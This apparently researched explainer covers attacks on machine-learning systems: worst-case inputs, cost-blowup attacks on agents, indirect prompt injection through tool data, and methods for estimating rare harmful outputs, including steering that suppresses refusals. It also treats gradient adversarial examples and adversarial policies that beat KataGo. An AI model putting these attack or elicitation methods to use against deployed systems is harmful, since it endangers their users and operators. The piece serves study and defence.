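# How attackers exploit rare inputs and ignored costs in machine-learning systems

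## The two weaknesses and the terms used to describe them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn their behaviour from data. To build such a system, engineers choose a goal that a computer can score, supply many examples, and run an algorithm that adjusts the system's internal numbers, called weights, until the score improves. This method leaves openings for attack that hand-written software does not have. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites cases in which altered images sent self-driving cars into oncoming lanes and made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

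A learned system can do well on almost all inputs and still fail badly on a few, which someone with a motive can find or plant. It can also get the right answer but use far more time, energy or money than the answer is worth, because its training did not penalize their use. The attacker is the person or program that chooses inputs, training data or surroundings to make a system misbehave, and the victim is the learned system under attack.

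Both weaknesses are gaps between the intended objective and the learned objective. The intended objective is what designers and users want, including the costs they want the system to avoid. The learned objective is the goal that best describes how the trained system behaves. Describing behavior this way does not imply that the system has motives, just as saying that a thermostat aims for 20 degrees does not imply that it has any.

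### Average error and worst-case error

Let f be the function that a trained classifier computes, x an input, and L(f(x)) the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from the standard recipe, which is to find the weights that minimise the expected loss over the distribution D that supplies the examples:

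average loss = E[L(f(x))], with x drawn from D

Nobody can compute that expectation exactly. Developers take a finite sample, average the loss over it, adjust the weights slightly to lower the average, and repeat. Each kind of input therefore affects the average in proportion to how often it appears. Suppose a classifier fails completely, with a loss of 1, on a kind of picture that appears once in a million. The failure adds only 0.000001 to the average, so training does little to correct it. A test on ten thousand new pictures would have about a 99% chance of missing it.

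An attacker does not draw from D. An attacker picks, and so cares about a different quantity:

worst-case loss = max L(f(x)), over every x in A

Here A is the set of inputs that the attacker can reach. If the bad picture is in A, the maximum is 1, and it would still be 1 if the picture turned up naturally once in a trillion. Such a picture is a failure input: an input or situation on which a system that usually works behaves badly. Rarity protects the victim only so far as it makes the search harder, and even Go programs stronger than any human have lost to opponents that searched for the right positions. (Language models add a complication, since they usually sample their output and may answer the same input differently each time. The chance that one fixed input produces a given behaviour is its elicitation probability.)

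Mądry and colleagues put the two quantities into one formula. For each ordinary example x, the attacker may add any change δ from a permitted set S, and the developer chooses weights θ to minimise the average damage:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

where y is the correct label. The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation is adversarial training, which means training a system on inputs chosen to make it fail. The attraction of the formula is that it comes with a guarantee, for if the loss is small for every change in S, then no attack within S can work.

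The result then depends on what S contains. Much of the research has allowed only tiny changes to an image, but Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) object in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that real attackers have no reason to stay within that limit. Malware need not resemble a harmless program as long as it gets past the detector, and someone trying to get a copyrighted picture past a filter can rotate it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines adversarial robustness as one minus the highest risk over all admissible attacks. Under that definition, admitting more attacks can lower a system's score but never raise it, so a score means little without the list of attacks it covers.

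Rare failures also matter when there is no attacker, but the remedy differs. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that without an attacker, standard engineering practice such as testing can cut the risk drastically. For deliberate misuse, they want testers to have extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers.

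Protection against the worst case also tends to lower average performance. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained two image networks of different sizes with an adjustable weight on robustness. In both, raising the weight lowered accuracy on ordinary images and increased it on attacked ones. A developer whose customers judge it by average performance therefore has a reason to keep the weight low. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) raised the possibility that worst-case robustness will keep lagging behind average capability. It added that the attacker may itself be a model, since a model in training can exploit flaws in the second model that scores it.

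The lag has not closed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This total shows that members of the public can find many such inputs, though it doesn't show how often the models fail.

### Ignored costs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers usually bill by the token. A tool is software the model can call, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions, commonly in a loop. A program sends the model a task, the model's output names a tool and its inputs, and the program runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt. Each turn uses tokens and may incur a fee.

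Why would a system run up such costs for nothing? Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a robot whose designers reward it only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. An objective that covers one aspect of the world treats the rest as free, and computing time can be a vase like any other. An ignored cost is a cost that people care about and to which the system's behaviour does not respond. In symbols:

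intended value = V − λR

V is the value of the task result, R the resources used, and λ the weight people give each unit of resource. A system with an ignored cost behaves as if λ were near zero.

Suppose success is worth $10 to an agent, and one more check costs $0.50 and raises the agent's estimate of its chance of success by 0.001. The check is worth 0.001 × $10, or one cent. With R in dollars and λ = 1, running it loses 49 cents, so a cost-aware agent stops. With λ = 0, the agent counts only the one-cent gain, so it runs the check and keeps running others that offer the same gain until something outside it intervenes. A hundred such checks cost $50 and add at most $1 of expected value. Any λ below 0.02 also leads the agent to run the check.

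The stopping rule in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) comes from 1991 work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's best choice minus the cost of computing. The agent should stop and act when no further computation has a positive value. The expected improvement is the agent's own estimate, which may be wrong, so an agent can compute for too long either because it overestimates the benefit of the next step or because it ignores the cost. To keep the cost-aware agent above checking, an attacker must make each check appear to add at least 0.05 to the chance of success, whereas any apparent gain is enough to keep the agent with λ = 0 going.

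Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tried to distinguish between these explanations. They gave seven agents two-hop questions, a limit of eight actions, and a search tool that could silently fail and return irrelevant paragraphs. Where the experimenters recorded judgments, the models labelled a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such labels in a row, five of the seven agents then answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one question of 284 at that point, but got 114 right when the surrounding software forced it to answer. Mistaken beliefs do not fully explain this behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B answered at 32 of the 595 decision points where its own probability estimates favoured answering immediately.

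These agents had not been told that searching cost anything. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test with a stated budget and a price of 0.05 per call, against 1 for a correct answer, the same ratio as $0.50 to $10. The smaller open models still waited for the deadline. The larger Qwen3-32B stopped partly in line with its own judgments, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of the evidence. So λ near zero describes some models well and others only roughly, and a model can react to a price without weighing it against the likely benefit of the next call.

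More capable models do not reliably avoid this problem. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to predict at each step how much more they would need to spend, and found a correlation of only about 0.35 between an agent's strength and its awareness of its budget. The sample is small, but *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) supports the same conclusion, citing earlier findings that leading models do not reliably carry out the cheapest adequate plan when tasks grow complex or tool prices change.

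Developers can train a model to use less computation. De Sabbata and colleagues rewarded a model for how much its reasoning raised the probability of the right answer and penalized it for every token of reasoning. On ordinary benchmark questions, Llama-3.1-8B then averaged 146 output tokens, against 215 under a comparable method without the penalty, and was at least as accurate. But a model that limits its reasoning on average may still fail to do so on some rare input, and that failure would be an example of both weaknesses.

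The choice of what to count also matters. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) keeps separate budgets for tokens and tool calls. It counts a successful call as one unit and a failed call as zero, even though a failed call can still take time. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) discounts the final reward to reflect the resources used in exploring, rather than subtracting a penalty.

### Integrity and availability

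Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker wants to break. An attack on integrity produces wrong behaviour, such as a misread road sign or a recommendation for a fraudulent product. An attack on availability keeps other people from getting timely and reliable service. (Their taxonomy has separate headings for theft of private information and for misuse, where a user gets round a model's restrictions, but attackers reach those ends through failure inputs as well.)

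A resource attack aims to make the victim use excess computation, energy, time or money. It belongs mostly under availability, but the formal definition hardly applies if a service stays fast and accurate while its owner's bill grows tenfold, because no other user has lost access. A test of accuracy would not detect the problem. The usual measure of a resource attack is its amplification factor, the resources used under attack divided by those used in a stated normal case. A request that normally takes 1,000 tokens and takes 20,000 under attack has a factor of 20. Availability attacks don't have to use extra resources. For example, an attacker can disable part of a chatbot's service by planting text that tells it not to use its search tool.

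### What the attacker knows and controls

Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the model's weights, design and training data. Few outsiders know that much about a commercial model, but researchers assume that the attacker does, and also knows about any defences, so that they can test the model against the worst case. An adaptive attack is one designed or retrained against the defence it faces. A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge and may only be able to send queries and read the replies. Grey-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the design but not the weights.

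Attacks work better when the attacker knows the model's internals, but they can also succeed without that knowledge. In 2017 the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against attacks prepared without access to it. An attacker who cannot query the target model can search for failure inputs on a model with public weights and then use them against the target. Vassilev and colleagues report that such inputs often work on both models. An attacker who can query the target may also use its replies to reconstruct parts of it, gaining some of the knowledge that a white-box attacker has.

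Attackers also differ in what they control. Anyone with an account controls the inputs they type. Someone who can alter part of the training data can plant a trigger, a pattern that later switches on a chosen misbehaviour. Because developers gather text from the open web, an attacker may only have to buy a lapsed domain that a dataset still lists. An attacker can control the weights by fine-tuning a model or by publishing a tampered one for others to download. Other attackers may control only the documents and web pages that a model reads while it works. Tools increase this risk because their output is added to the model's next prompt, so anyone who can write to a tool's data can write part of that prompt.

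That opening allows indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places text in material that a model will read, so that the model acts on it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its instructions and data as one run of text, with no dependable mark to separate the user's request from a sentence on a web page. The attacker needs no direct access to the application, and the person harmed is often the user who asked for help. Vassilev and colleagues list uses against integrity, such as false summaries, and against availability, where the attacker plants a short instruction to carry out a long, repetitive task before replying. Agents increase the risk because they act on what they read and feed each result into the next step, so a single tool's replies can draw an agent into a long, resource-intensive chain of calls.

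## How often rare failures occur and how that is estimated

The obvious way to find out how often a system fails is to run it many times and count the failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is one in a million, as it was for the rare picture in the previous section. Ten thousand tests will almost certainly miss the failure, but ten million uses will produce it ten times on average, with a 99.995% chance of at least one occurrence. A developer can therefore test a popular model for weeks without finding the failure, then hear of it on the day of release.

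A test with no failures limits how large the failure rate p can be. The limit is the rate at which n tests would all pass only 5% of the time, which is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p the left side is close to e^(−np), so np is about 3, and n tests without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above roughly 3/n. Ten thousand clean tests still allow a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean tests. Measuring a rate takes more tests than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes ten million runs.

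This arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble later use and that the grader recognises every failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to meet the first condition by testing unreleased models on past ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had the unreleased model write the next reply, which another model graded. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

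The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations, against a forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the live product, and report that they have since dealt with the difference they suspect mattered most. Sample size is harder to fix, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

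### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure rate of one in a million can come about in two ways. Let p(x) be the elicitation probability of input x, its chance of failing on a single try. The overall rate is then

failure rate = E[p(x)], with x drawn from D

where D is again the distribution of ordinary inputs. The rate is one in a million if every input fails once in a million tries. It is also one in a million if a single input in a million fails every time. A count of failures over mixed traffic gives the same answer for both, yet only the second system hands an attacker an input that always works.

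Kim and colleagues made about 100,000 versions of each template for a simple arithmetic word problem by varying the names and numbers, then took a majority vote over a model's repeated answers to each version. For each of three models, they found a template in which a single value of a single variable accounted for 81–86% of the failures. The open model gpt-oss-20b, for instance, repeatedly failed problems that required finding two-sevenths of a quantity. Taking the vote over more answers made the failures more concentrated, because voting removes random errors and leaves those that a model makes nearly every time.

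*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 plainly harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it complied with 1.6% of them. When the researchers instead sampled 10,000 replies to each request, they found at least one harmful reply for 74% of the requests. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. These results depend heavily on the accuracy of the model that judged the replies. If a judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies, that error alone would cause it to mark about 63% of requests as having a harmful reply.

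### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

Elicitation probabilities give more information than a count of failures, because a query that produced no failure in one try may have an elicitation probability p(x) of one in a billion or one in fifty. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures across far more queries than the developer has tested.

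Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest a developer should expect among n queries. A test of 1,000 queries gives direct evidence about Q(100) and Q(1,000), but the developer may need to know Q(100,000).

The method first turns each measured probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p(x))

The score rises with p(x). A probability of 1 in 100,000 scores −2.44, 1 in 1,000 scores −1.93, and one-half scores 0.37. Every score converts back into a valid probability, whereas a straight line drawn through raw probabilities would eventually exceed 1.

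Next, let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test, pair each with the logarithm of the fraction of queries that reach it, and fit a straight line by least squares:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives the reason to expect a line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distributions, and in one of them, the Gumbel family, log S becomes a straight line at high scores. The paper's case for the Gumbel family is an analogy with how a language model's loss falls during training, so the line is a sensible guess, and only the experiments can show whether it holds.

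The forecast follows from the definition of Q(n). If ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then S(ψ(n)) = 1/n, and so

−log n = aψ(n) + b

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

(The published version of the middle formula has log n − b, which does not follow from the line before it and appears to be a slip in the sign.)

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the fitted line puts Q(100) at 1 in 100,000 and Q(1,000) at 1 in 1,000. Then a is about −4.51 and b is about −15.62. For n = 100,000, log n is 11.51, the score is −0.91, and Q(100,000) is about 0.083. The worst query in the test would have failed about once in 1,000 tries, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is about one failure in 12 tries. With the published sign, the same numbers would put Q(100,000) at 99.8%.

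The same curve gives the probability that at least one of n queries produces a failure when the model answers each query once. This probability is 1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂))…(1 − p(xₙ)). In the experiments, it could be high even when no query had a high elicitation probability.

### How good the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. For each request, a model trained without refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They did this with two Claude models from 2024 and the versions of those models from before safety training. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, which extrapolates from typical queries instead of extreme ones.

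The error measure was the gap between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true probability. It averaged 1.7 for the Gumbel method and 2.4 for the baseline, or factors of about 50 and 250. The Gumbel forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of well over a thousand on average. Because most of the probabilities were tiny, the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. But a developer who multiplies a forecast by billions of queries needs the ratio of the forecast to the true probability to be close to one.

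The Gumbel method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they may persuade a developer to release a model. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average log error by 0.68 for the Gumbel method but by only 0.08 for the baseline. Each line is fitted to just ten points, so a few unusual queries in a small test can skew the whole forecast.

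Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would output one specific sentence containing the harmful information, because this can be calculated from the model's token probabilities in a single pass. The true risk is higher, since a model can put the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a keyword indicating the harmful information. The forecasts had an average log error of only 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. But a few hundred samples can't measure a probability of one in a million, so the forecasts covered a much narrower range, which made the task easier.

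### Making rare outputs common and correcting for it

Sampling replies until a failure appears is expensive, and this expense is what pushed Jones and colleagues towards fixed sentences. Importance sampling reduces it. The tester draws outputs from an altered model that fails often, then gives each output a weight that corrects for the alteration. If the original model gives output y the probability T(y) and the altered model gives it U(y), the estimate is

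estimated p(x) = average of h(y) × T(y)/U(y), with y drawn from the altered model

where h(y) is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is not. Say the original model fails once in 10,000 tries and the altered one fails once in ten, with every harmful output 1,000 times likelier than before. Five hundred draws from the altered model then contain about 50 harmful outputs, each counting for 1/1,000, and 50 × 0.001 / 500 gives back 1 in 10,000. Five hundred draws from the original model would have about a 5% chance of containing any harmful output at all.

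Angell and colleagues make the altered model by steering. They compare the original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction in which the two differ, and partly remove that direction while the model runs, which makes the model refuse less. Stronger steering produces more harmful outputs but also takes the altered model further from the original, which makes the weights erratic. To limit this, they blend in some of the original model's probabilities, or use the steered model for only the first tokens of a reply and the original for the rest. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

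The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of 10,000 ordinary samples, which are themselves imprecise for rare failures. Ten failures in 10,000, for example, are compatible with any rate from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The comparison also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no failure. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which the experiment cannot confirm. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed commercial model.

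A more basic danger is that the altered model may make some kinds of failure common but almost never produce others. Suppose a failure can happen in two ways, each with probability 5 in ten million. The altered model produces the first way 20% of the time and the second once in a billion draws. Almost every set of 500 draws will contain only the first way and give an estimate of about half the true rate, with weights that look steady. Very rarely, a set will include the second way, which has a weight of 500, and the estimate will jump to about 1. These rare jumps make the estimator correct on average, even though nearly every estimate is too low.

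Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to control this problem by training the altered model's weights and penalizing it for straying too far from the original. They checked their estimates on more than 300 artificial events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples each were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of runs. The models were small (the larger had about 2.6 billion parameters), and Yang and colleagues say that the penalty cannot recover a kind of failure that the search missed entirely.

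### Estimating how many inputs fail

These methods hold the input fixed. Earlier work instead fixed the rule for choosing the output and estimated how often a random input triggers a failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied very small models, of one, two and four layers, that always chose their most likely next token. The "failure" was the choice of one particular token, and the inputs were random strings from eight defined sources, such as English words or fragments of Python code. The researchers ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to learn the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 2¹⁶ model calls, about 65,000, which is too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

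Importance sampling was the most accurate method. It used the model's gradients, which show how a change in the input would affect the output, to draw more of the inputs that favoured the chosen token, then reweighted them to correct for the oversampling. Extrapolation, which fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and used it to estimate the probability of the rare event, was less accurate but still better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it does not require finding a failure. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can practically reverse, a search will not find an input that gives a chosen code, but one can still estimate the probability of that code by treating the output as random.

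Importance sampling returns an estimate of zero when its search finds nothing, which happened often. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule is undefined at zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the rule with one that accepts zeros and lets the user set how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. The ranking of methods depended on this setting. Parulekar and Liu's method often scored best when the two errors were penalized about equally, while Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method could score best when underestimates were penalized much more, because its estimates tended to be too high.

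The same kind of estimate applies to ignored costs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often random prompts make a model write excessively long replies, working from prompts and replies alone. They keep the prompts with the longest replies, vary them to get a new set with replies at least as long, and repeat. If three rounds each keep the top tenth, and 30% of the final set passes the target length, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. The method produced an estimate from as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the random prompts come from the vocabulary of a second model, and choosing a different second model changes the estimate. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a common standard for comparing models and warn against reading them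 as rates in actual use.

### Why rarity among users gives no protection against an attacker

Every estimate of an overall failure rate depends on a source of inputs, such as last month's ChatGPT traffic or random strings of Python, and an attacker can use a different one. Jones and colleagues forecast the results of hostile queries, but their simulated attacker drew all 100,000 queries from one fixed generator and learned nothing from the replies. They state that real adversaries may adapt, but they did not test how accurate the forecasts are when that happens.

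Suppose ordinary users type a certain input once in a trillion messages, and the model fails on it half the time. The input adds 5 in ten trillion to the overall failure rate. With a billion messages a day, ordinary users would set off the failure about once every five and a half years, and no test described above would detect it. An attacker who has the input needs two tries on average and has a 99.9% chance of success within ten. The attacker's chance of success on each try depends only on the elicitation probability, here one half, and not on how rarely ordinary users type the input. Even a low elicitation probability may be enough, since a short program can make the thousand tries needed on average to produce a one-in-a-thousand failure.

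Inputs that cause failures can also be close to ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without telling it to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. Ordinary sampling confirmed the general pattern on a subset of 100 requests. In 100 replies to each original wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply for 11% of the requests, and using the worst rewording of each raised that to 61%. A developer who measured only the original wordings would have had accurate numbers for those wordings but underestimated the risk.

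Someone who drew messages at random from ordinary traffic would need about a trillion of them to find the input in the example. But an attacker who can tell whether each change to an input has brought the model closer to failing can use that to choose the next change. The number of tries then depends on how much the attacker learns from each reply.

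## How attackers search for inputs that fail

An attacker who has the model's weights learns the most from each try, because the weights determine how each part of an input affects the output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) shows how to exploit this, starting with a classifier simple enough to work through by hand.

### Searching with the weights

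A linear classifier multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

It chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose an attacker may change each input number by at most ε and wants to raise the score. The best choice is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score up, and the total shift is

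shift = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. A larger image gives the attacker more numbers to change, so the shift grows with n even though no single change exceeds ε.

A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high contains 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store each one on a scale of 256 levels, and a change of one level, or 1/255 of the range, is too small to see. If the weights average 0.01 in size, changing every number by one level in the direction that raises the score adds 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. That reverses any decision with a score between −5.9 and 0. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would be about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller. A classifier can therefore handle random noise well and still fail under a chosen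 change that is no larger at any pixel.

A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it. The gradient of the loss supplies the weights of that function, one for each number in the input. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

change = ε × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

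In the best-known example, reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), an imperceptible change led a network to classify a panda as a gibbon. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a network that normally misread about 1% of handwritten digits. Their changes left the digits easy for people to read but raised the network's error rate to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

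They took this success as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation on networks made up of many linear pieces. An image and its attacked version lay on different pieces, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The sum above still explains how many tiny changes can add up, but it does not accurately describe real networks. Stronger attacks account for this nonlinearity by taking many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and trimming the total change whenever it exceeds ε.

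Adversarial training has made these attacks harder but has not stopped them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers, the newest from 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, classified 93.6% correctly without an attack and 75.3% when a standard set of four attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255. In 2017, the best network from Mądry and colleagues classified 46% correctly under attack. On ImageNet, a harder set with 1,000 categories, 30 robust models averaged 73.1% on unaltered photographs and 46.7% under attack, even though the attacks could make changes only half as large. Ordinary models of the same designs were about 8.5 percentage points more accurate on unaltered photographs.

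### Searching with queries alone

An attacker without the weights can't calculate the gradient directly, but can try several inputs and compare the results. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an evolutionary search. This method creates a batch of candidates, scores them with the model's output, and draws the next batch from around the best ones. Each search tried 22 images per round for at most 500 rounds, or 11,000 images. To keep the search manageable, it adjusted 130 settings of an image generator instead of 150,528 pixel values. The search needed the probabilities that the model assigned to each category, so a service that returns only the winning category gives an attacker less guidance.

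Reznik and colleagues searched for images that two robust ImageNet classifiers would confidently place in different categories. They looked for new images rather than small changes to existing photographs, then asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. The majority view of the other participants predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time, whereas each of the four classifiers did so about half the time. The classifiers' average had to be one half because the two used for each image always disagreed and exactly one could match each answer, but one classifier could still have done noticeably better than the others, and none did. Seventeen other robust models that had played no part in making the images agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Training against tiny changes thus leaves many images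 that people and models classify differently, and an attacker can find them without seeing any weights.

### KataGo and how it learned to play

An attacker who submits an image controls all of it, but an attacker in a game makes only half the moves and has to reach a position where the victim fails, even though the victim is playing to win.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. An empty point next to a connected group of stones is called a liberty, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

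KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is the strongest Go program available to the public. In July 2026 it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player. Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 18 points. He had asked for it because he thought humans could not beat AI in an even game, Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Shin lost the first game and won the next two, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

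Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked an earlier version of KataGo, the strongest at the time of their main experiments. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Its neural network's main outputs are a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next move, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. KataGo can play straight from the policy, but it normally uses the network to guide a tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move.

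The search starts from the current position and repeatedly walks down the tree of continuations, adding one new position each time. At KataGo's own turns, it follows the move with the highest priority:

priority = average value + α × p × √N / (1 + n)

The average value covers the positions explored so far beyond that move, and p is the move's probability under the policy. N is the number of positions explored beyond the current one, n is the number reached through this move, and α sets how much the search favours less-explored moves. On the opponent's turns, the search reverses the rule to look for the reply that is worst for KataGo. When the search ends, KataGo favours the move it has explored most. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions explored per move.

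This rule makes the search depend on the probabilities the network assigns to moves. Suppose α is 1 and the search has explored 100 positions. An untried move with a policy probability of 0.001 gets a bonus of only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, so the search will probably ignore it even if it is the only move that avoids defeat. When N reaches a million, the bonus would be 1, more than enough for the search to try the move. More search can therefore correct a bad policy, but the worse the policy is, the more visits this takes.

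KataGo learned by playing against itself, a method called self-play. After each game, training adjusts the policy to predict the moves that the search favored, and the value to predict who won. A better network improves the search, which then produces better moves to learn from. KataGo had played about 57 million of these games.

Self-play can leave weaknesses in a network because, in practice, the opponent is a copy with the same blind spots. If neither copy has any reason to create a certain kind of position, training includes few examples of it, and the network may remain poor at judging it. There was some reason to expect self-play to remove such weaknesses, since the opponent is always equally strong and always trying to win, and in idealised versions the players provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

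### Training an attacker against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker using most of KataGo's training method, but had it play against a copy of KataGo with fixed weights rather than against itself. The attacker learned only from its own turns. Because the victim never changed, the attacker could keep practising how to exploit any weakness it found.

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, which makes this a grey-box attack. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. The attacker's own network started from random weights and was much smaller, needing about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position. It would have learned little from losing every game, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one after winning more than half its games.

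Wang and colleagues also made the attacker's search predict KataGo's replies by drawing moves from KataGo's own policy. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find the strongest answer, so it would discard a trap that wins if KataGo answers wrongly but loses if KataGo answers correctly. Yet if KataGo's policy gives the wrong answers a combined probability of 90%, the trap beats KataGo nine times in ten. Drawing replies from that policy gave high scores to traps that KataGo tended to fall into.

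This is an exact model of KataGo without search, but it leaves out the corrections that KataGo makes when it searches. A more accurate version runs a complete KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the attacker's tree. That multiplies the attacker's computation by the number of visits KataGo uses, so Wang and colleagues trained with the simpler model and used the more accurate one only in some tests.

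### Winning by an early pass

The first attacker learned to win by getting KataGo to pass too early. It took a small territory in one corner, left the rest of the board to KataGo, and scattered a few weak stones there. KataGo could easily have captured most of them, but it passed instead. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game.

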